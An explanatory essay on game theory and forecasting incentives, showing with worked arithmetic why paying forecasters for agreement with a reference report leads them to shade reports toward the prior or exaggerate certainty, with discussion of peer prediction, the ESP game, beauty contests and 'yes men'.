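# Why paying forecasters for agreement with a reference report is not truthful

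## What is being paid for when a forecaster is paid for agreement?

Information elicitation without verification is a branch of game theory that studies how to get honest reports from people when nobody can check those reports against the facts. Most forecasting contests don't need it, because the organiser can wait for the election or the storm and pay forecasters according to how their probabilities compare with what happened. For some questions, no outcome can be observed. The organiser can instead pay a forecaster for agreeing with a second forecaster, but the forecaster can then often earn more by stating something other than an honest belief.

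In the summer of 2020, for *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked two teams of experienced forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the federal government immediately made masks compulsory in public spaces. Just under 379,000 people died. The forecasters thought a mandate would save about 30,000 lives, but nobody can ever check that estimate because the government didn't impose one. If it had, the number of deaths without a mandate would have been unknown instead.

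Asking for an ordinary conditional forecast ("how many will die if a mandate passes?") and paying only if the mandate passes does not help much either. Governments are more likely to order masks when an epidemic is going badly, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

Questions about policy effects are one kind of uncheckable question, and *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives others. The "quality" of a product may have no objective measure. How often a car breaks down is objective, but only the owner knows it. An admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can make a negative rating come true. Some outcomes arrive too late for payments based on them to motivate anyone now. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) adds a case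 in which the outcome is visible but prevents payment. A firm that promises to reward accurate forecasts of its own bankruptcy will not be around to pay those who predicted it.

A flat fee gives forecasters no financial reason to think hard about a question, because they receive the same amount either way. When the true answer isn't available, the closest substitute is the answer of another competent person who has studied the same question, so the sponsor compares the two answers and pays more the closer they are. Lehmann describes rewarding matching reports as the simplest approach, but advises against any such method when the truth can be obtained. Even a small chance of checking the truth is enough to base payment on it. If a sponsor wants forecasters' beliefs about whether ten studies would replicate, and can afford to rerun one, it can score everyone on that one.

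### Signals and beliefs

The forecaster is the person whose report earns the payment, and the reference is the person whose report sets it. The outcome is the fact in dispute, whether or not anyone will ever observe it. Both people start from the prior, which is the probability everyone would assign from shared information alone. Each also has a private signal, which is evidence the other lacks.

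In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is either good or bad, and the prior probability that it is good is 0.5. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. If 100 buyers have good products and 100 have bad ones, 85 of the first group and 45 of the second are pleased. A pleased buyer is therefore one of 130 people, 85 of whom have a good product, and should believe with probability 85/130, or about 0.65, that the product is good. A disappointed buyer is one of 70, 15 of whom have a good product, and should put the probability at about 0.21.

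The forecaster forms an honest belief, p, by Bayesian updating, which means starting from the prior and shifting it according to how much more likely the evidence is under one answer than under the other. The forecaster then states a report, q, which need not equal p. The reference's report is r.

### When the outcome is there to see

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if forecasters maximize their expected payment by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* and warn that intuitively appealing rules may not be proper.

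The obvious payment rule does not reward truthful reports. It pays a forecaster who reports probability q an amount q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.65 expects to be paid 0.545 for reporting 0.65 and 0.65 for reporting 1. The forecaster should therefore claim certainty, and the sponsor learns only whether the belief was above or below one half.

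The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, cures this. It pays ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The argument for honesty takes three lines:

Expected payment: p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Slope as q rises: p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope is positive while q is below p, zero at q = p, and negative above it.

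The honest report is therefore the single best report. With p = 0.65, the expected payment is −0.647 for reporting 0.65, −0.693 for reporting 0.5, and −0.874 for reporting 0.9. Reporting 0.9 lowers the expected payment so much because the forecaster gets ln 0.1 if the event does not happen, and the logarithm falls steeply near zero. The payments need not be negative in practice because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the sponsor can multiply every score by a positive constant and add another constant without changing the incentive.

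Public forecasting sites use rules of this type. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Metaculus scores forecasters with the logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, a strictly proper rule based on squared errors.

### When the reference stands in for the outcome

Now take the outcome away. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, keep the logarithmic score and put the reference's report where the outcome used to be. One way to picture the change is a wheel. If the reference says 0.8, the sponsor spins a wheel that lands on "yes" 80% of the time, treats the result as though it were the outcome, and pays the logarithmic score. Spinning the wheel adds luck to the payment for no benefit, so the sponsor skips the spin and pays the average:

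Payment = r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

This is the cross-entropy payment. It equals cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so the forecaster earns more when cross-entropy is lower. For any r, the forecaster earns the most by reporting q = r. If the reference is 0.8, a report of 0.8 pays −0.500 and a report of 0.65 pays −0.555.

The forecaster does not know r when choosing q, though, and has to work with an expectation. Suppose for now that nothing the forecaster says can change what the reference will say. The payment is a straight-line function of r, so averaging over the possible values of r just replaces r with its mean, E[r]:

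Expected payment = E[r] ln q + (1 − E[r]) ln(1 − q)

This is the earlier expression with E[r] in place of p, so the same three lines show that the best report is q = E[r]. Suppose the forecaster thinks the reference is equally likely to report 0.5 or 0.9. The best report is 0.7, with an expected payment of −0.611. Reporting 0.5 would give −0.693, and reporting 0.9 would give −0.765. Only the mean of the possible reference reports matters, not their spread. The same step works for any proper rule, not just the logarithmic one, because, as *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) notes, the expected score under any such rule is linear in the distribution that supplies the outcome.

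Karger and colleagues used a different formula. They asked each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast, and paid according to the squared distance between the prediction and the actual median. The forecaster's best report is still the mean of their beliefs about r, because the mean also minimises expected squared distance. If a sponsor paid by absolute distance, the best report would be the median of those beliefs rather than the mean, but this difference is minor because both rules pay the forecaster for predicting r.

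The difference is that p, the forecaster's own belief about the outcome, no longer appears in the expected payment. It matters only so far as it helps the forecaster guess r. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 30% chance, but expects the reference to say 0.7 on average, should report 0.7. The sponsor wanted the forecaster's belief about masks but is paying for a prediction of a colleague's report. Paying for agreement therefore produces honest forecasts only if an honest, well-informed forecaster should expect the reference to match their own belief on average (E[r] = p).

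The answer depends partly on what the reference sees. In one arrangement, the forecaster's report stays hidden until the reference has answered. The paired teams in Reciprocal Scoring worked this way, and so do the games that Waggoner and Chen (2014) analyse in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, where two players answer the same query at the same time and earn more the closer their answers are. Here the forecaster cannot influence r, and the derivation above applies as it stands. The forecaster is tempted to hedge toward the prior, much as a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because the other player probably won't know the species.

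In the other arrangement, the reference sees the forecaster's report. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a market in which people report one after another and the last person, who has seen all the earlier reports, serves as the reference. This reference has the advantage of knowing more, but r now depends on q, so the forecaster can no longer treat E[r] as fixed and may gain by misleading the reference.

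### What "truthful" means

When a forecaster is paid by a logarithmic score against the real outcome, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever anyone else does. This is not true when the forecaster is paid for agreement. If whoever writes the reference report is going to put 0.99 out of mischief, the forecaster's best report is also 0.99. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) concludes that once one person's pay depends on another person's report, it makes no sense to analyse a single participant's behaviour in isolation, and one has to ask which combinations of behaviour are stable.

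A payment is truthful if honesty is each participant's best response when the others are honest. Miller and colleagues call the case strict when honesty is the only best response. An honest reference states the belief that follows from everything it has seen, and if it can see the forecaster's report, it takes that report at face value. A payment is therefore not truthful if some forecaster facing an honest reference can expect to earn more by reporting something other than their belief. This test covers only the incentive, since many people tell the truth even when it costs them money.

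The standard is also fairly weak, because a truthful payment may allow other stable outcomes. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, with a large prize if all three answers match. They could all do the modelling and say 500 million, but they could also all say zero without doing any modelling, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer.

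Four assumptions run through the analysis. Srinivasan and colleagues make all of them, and Miller and colleagues make close versions.

- Common prior. Before looking at private evidence, everyone assigns the same probabilities, and everyone knows this. Any disagreement then comes from different evidence. For a question as politically charged as mask mandates this is a generous assumption.

- Risk neutrality. Participants update correctly and care only about their average payment. Scoring against real outcomes needs this too, as Lehmann notes: a forecaster who dislikes risk will drift toward 0.5, where the payment is the same whatever happens. Caring only about the payment also rules out the adviser who wants a particular policy to win.

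- Distinct signals lead to distinct beliefs. No two pieces of evidence leave a participant with the same probability, so anyone who sees an honest report can work out which signal lay behind it. This costs little. If two signals do lead to the same belief, one can relabel them as a single signal.

- Signals are independent given the outcome. Once the truth is fixed, one person's evidence says nothing further about the other's. Two buyers of the same product satisfy this if each has an ordinary, separate experience of it. Two forecasters who privately read the same leaked memo do not. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee of honesty in ordinary prediction markets, where the outcome does eventually arrive, covers this same class of cases.

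Under the last assumption, the signals are still related because both depend on the truth. In the product example, a pleased buyer should put the probability that the next buyer is pleased at 0.71, and a disappointed buyer should put it at 0.54. Without that link, a private signal would not help a forecaster predict the reference, so a payment for agreement would give the forecaster no reason to use it. But the link is loose enough that even the disappointed buyer, who thinks the product is probably bad, expects the next buyer to be pleased more often than not.

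## Why does a forecaster whose report is hidden shade it toward the prior?

A reference who cannot see the forecaster's report lacks the forecaster's evidence, so they update the prior only on their own private signal. A forecaster with strong evidence should therefore expect the reference's report to be, on average, closer to the prior than the forecaster's own belief is. Under a payment for agreement, the best report is the expected reference report, E[r], so the forecaster earns the most by shading their report toward the prior.

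### How far to move

Srinivasan and colleagues calculate the size of the move in a lemma, which takes a simple form for a yes/no question. Let c be the reference's starting belief, meaning the probability the reference gives to "yes" before using their own signal. When the report is hidden, c is the prior. The reference may receive any one of several signals. Suppose a particular signal turns up with probability a if the answer is yes and with probability b if the answer is no. By Bayes' rule, an honest reference who receives it reports

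r = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

The forecaster doesn't know which signal the reference will get, but can work out the average report for each answer. If the answer is no, each signal turns up with probability b, so the average is the sum of b × r over all the signals:

Average report if the answer is no: cM, where M is the sum over signals of ab / (ca + (1 − c)b)

If the answer is yes, it is easier to average 1 − r, the probability the reference gives to "no". That comes to (1 − c)M, so

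Average report if the answer is yes: 1 − (1 − c)M

The forecaster believes "yes" with probability p and weights the two averages accordingly. The terms containing pcM cancel, which leaves

E[r] = (1 − M)p + Mc

The weighting step assumes that signals are independent given the outcome. If they weren't, the forecaster's own signal would give information about the reference's signal even with the outcome fixed, and the forecaster would have to adjust both averages.

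M is a weight between 0 and 1. If the reference's signals are worthless, a equals b for every signal, so M is 1 and the forecaster should report the prior. If the signals settle the question, every signal is impossible under one answer or the other, so M is 0 and the forecaster should report p, just as if the report were scored against the outcome itself.

Srinivasan and colleagues write the result as p + Δ, where Δ is the forecaster's correction to their own belief. In the notation here, they get Δ by multiplying c(1 − c)M by (c − p)/(c(1 − c)). The c(1 − c) cancels, so Δ = M(c − p), which gives the formula above, p + M(c − p). They add that neither hiding the report nor removing all the information the two people share makes Δ zero. In both cases, the forecaster moves toward what an observer without the missing information would believe.

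### A forecaster who believes 80%

Suppose the prior is 50% and the forecaster has evidence that justifies a belief of 80%. The reference will receive one signal, favourable or unfavourable, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. For the favourable signal, a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, so its term in M is 0.21/0.5, or 0.42. The unfavourable signal swaps the two numbers and adds another 0.42. M is therefore 0.84, and

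E[r] = 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.548

Averaging the reference's two possible reports, weighted by their probabilities, gives the same answer. An honest reference reports 0.7 after a favourable signal and 0.3 after an unfavourable one. The forecaster thinks the reference has a 62% chance of getting a favourable signal (0.8 × 0.7 from the case where the answer is yes, plus 0.2 × 0.3 from the case where it is no). The expected report is therefore 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.548.

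So a forecaster who believes 80% should report about 55%, which has an expected payment of −0.689. Honestly reporting 80% has an expected payment of −0.850, which is worse than the −0.693 that someone who had never looked at the question would get by repeating the prior.

Even certainty would barely change a forecaster's best report. A forecaster who knew the answer was yes would expect the reference report to average 0.58, and one who knew it was no would expect it to average 0.42. Whatever a forecaster believes, the best report lies between 0.42 and 0.58.

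The payment also does little to motivate research, which was its purpose. When reports are scored against the real outcome, a forecaster who finds the evidence that justifies 80% and reports it honestly raises the expected payment by 0.193 over repeating the prior. When they are scored against this reference, the same evidence raises it by less than 0.005, and only if the forecaster shades by the right amount. A sponsor would have to multiply the payments by about forty to restore the original incentive.

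The shading is more severe for an unlikely event. Suppose the prior is 10% and the forecaster has found evidence that justifies 40%, perhaps a warning of a disaster. If the reference has the same 70% signal as before, M rises to 0.94 and the best report is 12%, so close to the prior that the sponsor would hardly notice the warning. In the earlier product example, M is 0.82, so the disappointed buyer, who believes 0.21, does best to report 0.45.

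The forecaster shades the report less when the reference is more accurate. In the 80% example, a reference signal that is right 90% of the time lowers M to 0.36 and raises the best report to 69%, while one that is right only 60% of the time leaves the best report at 51%. Giving the reference more signals also lowers M and raises the best report.

The forecaster discounts only private evidence. If a published study moves everybody from 50% to 70%, then c becomes 0.7 and the forecaster shades toward 70%. A forecaster who has read the study and talked to an insider has an incentive to report what the study implies and leave out most of what the insider said.

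A sponsor who knew the prior and M could reverse the shading, since (0.548 − 0.84 × 0.5)/0.16 gives back 0.8. The original peer-prediction method builds a correction of this general kind into the payment. But the arithmetic works only if the reference is honest, and a reference paid in the same way as the forecaster has the same reason to shade.

### When both sides shade

Suppose each person has one signal that is right 70% of the time, the prior is 50%, and each earns the cross-entropy payment against the other's report. Honest reports are 0.70 after a favourable signal and 0.30 after an unfavourable one. A person with a favourable signal gives a 58% chance to the other's signal being favourable too (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Against an honest partner, the best report is

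0.58 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.30 = 0.532

The partner can make the same calculation, though, and will then report 0.532 or 0.468 instead of 0.70 or 0.30. The best reply to that is 0.58 × 0.532 + 0.42 × 0.468, or 0.505. Each further round of reasoning leaves the report only 16% as far from 0.5 as it was before.

| Rounds of reasoning | Report after a favourable signal | Report after an unfavourable signal |
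|---|---|---|
| None (honest) | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| One | 0.532 | 0.468 |
| Two | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Three | 0.501 | 0.499 |

The reports approach 0.5 without reaching it, so one might hope that some other pair of strategies is stable and still carries information. There is none. Let the forecaster report u after a favourable signal and v after an unfavourable one, and let the reference report x and y in the same two cases. If the forecaster is responding as well as possible, then

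u = 0.58x + 0.42y

v = 0.42x + 0.58y

Subtracting gives u − v = 0.16(x − y). The same reasoning applies to the reference, so x − y = 0.16(u − v). Together these give u − v = 0.0256(u − v), which is possible only if u = v. Then x = y too, and substituting this into the first equation shows that both people report the same number, whatever they have seen. Randomising adds no other possibilities because each person has a single best reply, which depends only on the mean of the other's report.

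Every equilibrium of this example is therefore uninformative, meaning that all forecasters ignore their private signals when they report. The shared report can be any number, not only 0.5, because the best reply to any fixed report is to match it. The rounds in the table lead to 0.5 because they begin with honest reports.

A sponsor can stop the process after one round by paying the reference a flat fee, because the reference then earns the same whatever it reports and has no reason to shade. Even then, the forecaster reports 0.532 when they believe 0.70.

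### Woodcocks and birds

Something similar happened with words in the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) to get people to label images on the web. The game paired strangers online at random, showed both the same picture, and gave them points once they had both typed the same word. They could not communicate, and their instructions were only to "think like each other", not to describe the picture. In four months, 13,630 players produced almost 1.3 million labels, which were mostly good descriptions.

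The labels were also rather general. Von Ahn and Dabbish noticed that the first word a pair agreed on was often something like "man" or "picture", so they made each agreed word taboo for later pairs who saw the same picture, and those pairs had to look for something more specific. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, in *Rethinking the ESP Game* (2008), objected that the game still encouraged "obvious" labels, which a language model could often have deduced from the labels already attached to the picture. Taboo words have no equivalent for probabilities, because if a sponsor banned the report 0.5, players could settle on some other number.

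Waggoner and Chen illustrate the pull toward general labels with a player who calls a woodcock a "bird". They conclude that the information a sponsor can count on getting from such a game is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if, whenever it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, "dog" is common knowledge if both players can always tell dogs from other animals, but "dachshund" is not if one of them can't tell a dachshund from other dogs, even if the other player is an expert on the breed.

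Waggoner and Chen describe such answers by placing reports on a scale of specificity instead of dividing them into truthful and untruthful. On the second of August, a player could report the date, the month or the season. "Summer" is vague but not false, provided the player would say "summer" on every other summer day. The scale runs from reports that use everything the player knows to reports that use only the prior.

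Their main result is that paying for agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. Two people who use only common knowledge will calculate the same answer, so they agree perfectly, and either would be paid less for saying anything else. In the example with two 70% signals, neither person knows what the other has seen, so their common knowledge is only the prior, and the equilibrium report is 0.5.

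This is more useful to some sponsors than to others. A sponsor who wants pictures labelled may need only "dog". A sponsor can also choose players who have more in common, and von Ahn and Dabbish suggest that students shown pictures of their own professors might type names where other players would type "man". Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, make the same point about experts, whose common knowledge may include good answers to technical questions. A sponsor who consults several forecasters because each might know something the others don't will find it much less useful.

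### Could a cleverer payment do better?

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment scheme can guarantee anything more specific than common knowledge unless it restricts what the players might know and how their information is related. Their proof uses a player who is much better informed than everybody else. Suppose one person has seen evidence about the outcome and the others have seen nothing. The others' reports can't vary with that evidence, so the expert faces the same set of reports whether the evidence is good or bad. Whichever answer pays the most in one case also pays the most in the other, so no payment rule can give the expert a strict incentive to answer differently in the two cases.

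This result leaves room for repairs because the usual assumptions rule out that case. The reference has their own signal, which is related to the forecaster's through the truth. A payment can use that relation, though the cross-entropy payment uses it badly.

Uninformative equilibria are harder to get rid of. Waggoner and Chen show that virtually every scheme without verification has them. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that a popular website might tell everyone to type "a" for every picture. To defend against this, they paired people at random and, if they detected such a campaign, would match the culprits with recordings of earlier games.

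### Means, medians and modes

Waggoner and Chen assume that payments depend on the distance between two answers. This distance must be zero exactly when the answers are identical, the same in both directions, and no greater than the sum of the two answers' distances to any third answer. Cross-entropy does not meet this definition, because exchanging q and r changes its value, and it is 0.693 rather than zero when two people both report 0.5.

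The results about repeated reasoning carry over anyway. For questions about a mean, Waggoner and Chen pay players by squared distance, which has the same best reply as the cross-entropy payment. A theorem Samet proved in 1998 then covers both cases. If people share a common prior, the first person's expectation of the second person's expectation of the first person's expectation, and so on, converges to the expectation based on common knowledge alone. A probability is the mean of a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so reported probabilities converge in the same way, as they did in the table.

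The reasoning can go badly wrong when players report the most likely value, or mode. In Waggoner and Chen's example, the world is in one of three states, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The answer to a question is yes in the first state and no in the other two. Ann (the names are added here) learns only whether the world is in the first state, and Bob learns only whether it is in the third. Each says yes or no, and they earn a point if their answers match.

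If Bob is honest, he says yes whenever the world is in one of the first two states, because the first is slightly more likely than the second. When Ann learns that the world is not in the first state, she knows that the answer is no. But she gives the second state a 58% chance, and she knows Bob will say yes in that state, so she says yes too. Ann now says yes in every state, and Bob's best reply is to do the same. Both then say yes even in the third state, where they know for certain that the answer is no. Answering from common knowledge alone would have been right 60% of the time. Waggoner and Chen show that the example can be made arbitrarily extreme, with players who always give an answer that is almost never right.

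Medians have the same problem, so the choice between squared and absolute distance can have large effects, though it seemed minor when the forecaster was just predicting r. The disappointed buyer gives a 54% chance to the next buyer being pleased and reporting 0.65, so under absolute distance the disappointed buyer's best report is 0.65. Pleased buyers would also report 0.65, so every buyer would tell the sponsor that the product is probably good. Squared distance or cross-entropy would at least have kept the disappointed buyer's first reply below one half, at 0.45.

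### Beauty contests

John Maynard Keynes described this kind of reasoning when he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice wins. Each reader therefore has to guess what the others will choose, knowing that they are guessing too.

*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) turns the comparison into a model of share prices. Its traders hold an asset only briefly, so they care about what the next traders will pay for it. Today's price depends on the average expectation of tomorrow's price, which depends on the average expectation of the price the day after. A single person's expectation of what they will believe tomorrow equals what they believe today. This rule fails for averages over people with different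 information, so prices give too much weight to public information. The same failure appears in the table, where someone who believes 0.70 expects an honest partner to report 0.532. The prior there corresponds to the public information in the model.

Unlike an unanswerable question, a share eventually pays out. The last traders in the model care about its true value, and the distortion grows with the number of trading rounds left before the payout. Two forecasters who are paid only for matching each other never reach a date when the true value determines what they earn.

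Real people may stop reasoning after only a few steps. Experimenters often describe them with level-k models, in which a level-0 player does something simple, a level-1 player responds to that, and so on. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) tested such models in a beauty-contest game. The models predicted behaviour well when players all had the same information and a strong reason to coordinate. They did much worse when players had private information, as in the case of a forecaster and a reference, so it would be unwise to treat the later rows of the table as a forecast of what people will do. Still, the first round alone removes 84% of the distance between an honest report and the prior, so a sponsor can lose most of the information even if forecasters reason only one step.

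### Yes men

In an office, the reference report is often the boss's opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies firms that have no objective measure of a worker's output and rely on a supervisor's opinion instead. In the model, as the blog post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to estimate some quantity, such as the best setting for a design. The boss already has a rough estimate, and a worker can get a better one with effort. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The worker then has a reason to find out what the boss thinks and report that.

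Prendergast's worker may have some idea of the boss's opinion and can move toward it, whereas a forecaster who knows nothing about the reference's private signal can only fall back on the prior. Both report their best guess at what the other person will say, so a forecaster can gain a lot by spying on the reference. In the example with a 50% prior and a 70% signal, a forecaster who discovered the reference's signal could match the report exactly and raise the expected payment by 0.082 over repeating the prior. That is about eighteen times what the forecaster could gain from the evidence that justified a belief of 80%. Multiplying all the payments would increase the rewards for research and spying in the same proportion.

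Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honest advice. *Why Yes Men* objects that a boss in the model should keep quiet until the worker has reported, while real bosses who surround themselves with yes men usually make their opinions well known. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

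Competition between workers doesn't necessarily prevent this shading. In *Yes Men in Tournaments* (2013), Nyman and Cummins model employees who gather private information and compete for a prize based on rank. The competition can lead them to make investment decisions that agree too closely with preconceived notions, which is similar to shading toward the prior.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute Prendergast's conclusion that firms must choose between effort and honesty. They show that a firm can get both with what they call an integrity contract. If they are right, yes men result from how the firm rewards agreement, and a firm that cannot check the truth can still do better than paying for closeness to the boss's view.

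## Why does a forecaster whose report is visible gain by misleading the reference?

A reference who reads an honest report before answering can start from the forecaster's belief instead of the prior, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to shade the report. But a reference who trusts reports will also start from a false one. The forecaster can therefore influence the answer that determines the payment, and can often earn more by claiming to be nearly sure than by admitting doubt.

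In the notation used so far, the reference's starting belief c is now the report q instead of the prior. The expected reference report becomes

E[r] = (1 − M)p + Mq

The prior no longer appears because the report already includes it. The size of M now depends partly on the report, because the formula for M contains c.

### An honest forecaster expects agreement

If the forecaster is honest, q equals p, and the two terms add up to p whatever the value of M:

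E[r] = p

Srinivasan and colleagues call this the martingale property. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, and a rational person's probability is a martingale. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) explain in *Information Validates the Prior* that nobody can expect new information to move their own belief in a particular direction. A person who expected tomorrow's evidence to raise their probability should have raised it already. If the forecaster reports honestly, the reference starts from the forecaster's own belief, so predicting the reference's next belief is like predicting one's own.

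The forecaster who believes 80% faces a reference with one 70% signal. If the forecaster reports honestly, the reference will report 0.903 after a favourable signal and 0.632 after an unfavourable one. The forecaster gives the favourable signal a 62% chance, so the reference's expected report is 0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.80. When the forecaster's report was hidden, it was 0.548.

So the condition for honest forecasts, E[r] = p, holds here only because the forecaster told the truth. That condition was enough when the forecaster could not influence the reference. Here, after a false report q, the forecaster expects the reference to end up somewhere between p and q. If M is 0.9 and the forecaster overstates by ten percentage points, the reference's expected report rises by nine points, and the forecaster misses it by only one.

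A forecaster loses little by lying if the reference moves toward their visible report. Lying becomes profitable because the cross-entropy payment is higher when two people agree on an extreme number than when they agree on a moderate one. Two people who both report 0.5 earn −0.693 each, while two who both report 0.99 earn −0.056 each, so a forecaster who can move the reference would rather agree at 0.99.

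### A near coin-flip reported as a near-certainty

Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme example in an appendix. The prior is 0.5, and the forecaster receives one of two signals, after which they should believe either 0.49 or 0.99. These beliefs must average to the prior, so the signal that leads to 0.99 appears only 2% of the time. The reference has almost no evidence of their own, since their signal multiplies the odds by either 0.99 or 1.01.

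Suppose the forecaster gets the weak signal and honestly reports 0.49. The reference then reports about 0.487 or 0.492, and the forecaster earns about −0.693 either way. If the forecaster instead reports 0.99, the reference believes the strong signal appeared and also reports about 0.99. Srinivasan and colleagues put the payment for this lie at about −0.055, though direct arithmetic gives −0.056.

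The forecaster therefore gains about 0.637 by lying, even though they think the event is slightly more likely not to happen. If the sponsor could score the same lie against the real outcome, the forecaster would expect a score of −2.354, because they see a 51% chance of scoring ln 0.01.

### What a lie gains and what it costs

As before, a report of q has an expected payment of E[r] ln q + (1 − E[r]) ln(1 − q). Writing E[r] as p + M(q − p) and collecting terms gives

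p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) + M(q − p) ln(q/(1 − q))

An honest forecaster expects p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Subtracting this leaves the gain from the lie, which Srinivasan and colleagues derive in the proof of one of their theorems:

Gain = M(q − p) ln(q/(1 − q)) − KL(p‖q)

where

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how poorly a report q matches a belief p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It equals what a forecaster who believes p would expect to lose by reporting q if the sponsor could score the report against the real outcome, so the penalty for lying is the same here as in an ordinary forecasting contest.

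The other term is new. M(q − p) is the distance the lie moves the reference's expected report. The forecaster's payment changes by ln(q/(1 − q)) for each unit that the reference's report rises. This logarithm is positive if q is above one half and negative if it is below, so a forecaster who has reported above one half gains when the reference's report rises.

In the appendix example, M is almost exactly 1. The forecaster gains 0.5 × ln 99, or about 2.298, by moving the reference and loses 1.661 through the divergence, for a net gain of 0.637.

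### Only a claim of greater certainty can pay

A lie loses money if q − p and ln(q/(1 − q)) have opposite signs, because the first term of the formula is then negative. This happens whenever the forecaster moves the report toward 50% without reaching it, for example by reporting 0.6 instead of 0.8.

If the two have the same sign, the gain grows with M, so it can't exceed its value at M = 1. With M at 1, the reference simply repeats the report, and the forecaster earns q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is the entropy of q with its sign reversed. Entropy, written H, measures the uncertainty in a probability: it is 0.693 at one half and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The honest payment is the entropy of p with its sign reversed, so

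Gain ≤ H(p) − H(q)

A profitable lie q must therefore have lower entropy than the honest belief p, so q must be further from 0.5 than p is, on either side. A forecaster who believes 0.3 might gain by reporting 0.2 or 0.8, but never by reporting 0.6. In their proof, Srinivasan and colleagues list only exaggerations on the same side of 0.5 as the honest belief, although their example moves from 0.49 to 0.99. The omission doesn't affect the proof, because the inequality they then use covers both cases.

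A forecaster who already holds the most certain belief that their evidence could produce therefore has no profitable lie. In the earlier example with a 50% prior and 70% signals, the only possible beliefs, 0.7 and 0.3, are equally certain, so showing the report to the reference is enough to make honesty the forecaster's best policy. Reporting one belief as the other gains nothing even if the reference is ignorant, and loses about 0.047 if the reference also has a 70% signal.

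A pleased buyer can expect a higher payment for writing a bad review, because bad experiences are rarer with this kind of product and therefore more informative about it. A disappointed buyer's belief of 0.21 is more certain than a pleased buyer's 0.65. If another buyer serves as the reference and reads the first buyer's report, M is 0.89 for a report of 0.21. A pleased buyer who claims to be disappointed then lowers the expected reference report from 0.65 to 0.26, which raises the expected payment from −0.645 to −0.581.

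### A reference with real evidence

The reference in the appendix example knows almost nothing, so an ordinary reference might be harder to mislead. Suppose the prior is 0.7 and the forecaster's evidence leads to a belief of either 0.6 or 0.9. The forecaster has the weaker evidence and believes 0.6. The reference has a signal that is right 70% of the time.

An honest report of 0.6 has an expected payment of −0.673. If the forecaster reports 0.9 instead, the reference will say 0.955 after a favourable signal and 0.794 after an unfavourable one. The forecaster, who still believes 0.6, gives the favourable signal a 54% chance. The expected reference report is therefore

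0.54 × 0.955 + 0.46 × 0.794 = 0.881

The formula gives the same number, since M is 0.936 and 0.6 + 0.936 × 0.3 = 0.881. The expected payment is −0.367, so the forecaster gains about 0.31 by lying. Moving the reference adds 0.617 to the expected payment, and the divergence subtracts 0.311. The entropy bound for this lie is 0.348, so the reference's evidence reduces the forecaster's possible gain by only about an eighth, compared with a reference that has no evidence of its own.

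The forecaster's evidence lowered the probability from 0.7 to 0.6, but the sponsor sees a report of 0.9. The reference's report doesn't protect the sponsor, because the lie distorts it too. A reference who received an unfavourable signal would have reported 0.391 after an honest report, but reports 0.794 after the lie. The sponsor then sees two forecasters who seem to agree that the event is likely.

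The reference's own evidence reduces the gain from lying. Kartik, Lee and Suen prove that when two people know they start with different beliefs, each expects new evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own on average, though not past it, and expects better evidence to bring it closer still. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and has misled the reference into starting from 0.9 is in a similar position. If the reference then sees a signal that is right 90% of the time, its expected report falls to 0.783 and the forecaster's gain falls to 0.09. If the signal is right 95% of the time, the lie loses money. Finding how many ordinary signals would make the lie unprofitable takes a separate calculation.

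### Small exaggerations

The forecaster in that example has only two believable reports. Now suppose the forecaster's evidence could have led to any of a continuous range of beliefs, so that the reference would believe a slight exaggeration. Let d be the size of the exaggeration, q − p. For small d,

Benefit ≈ M × d × ln(p/(1 − p))

Loss ≈ d² / (2p(1 − p))

The benefit shrinks in proportion to the size of the exaggeration, d, while the loss shrinks in proportion to d². The benefit is therefore larger than the loss when d is small enough.

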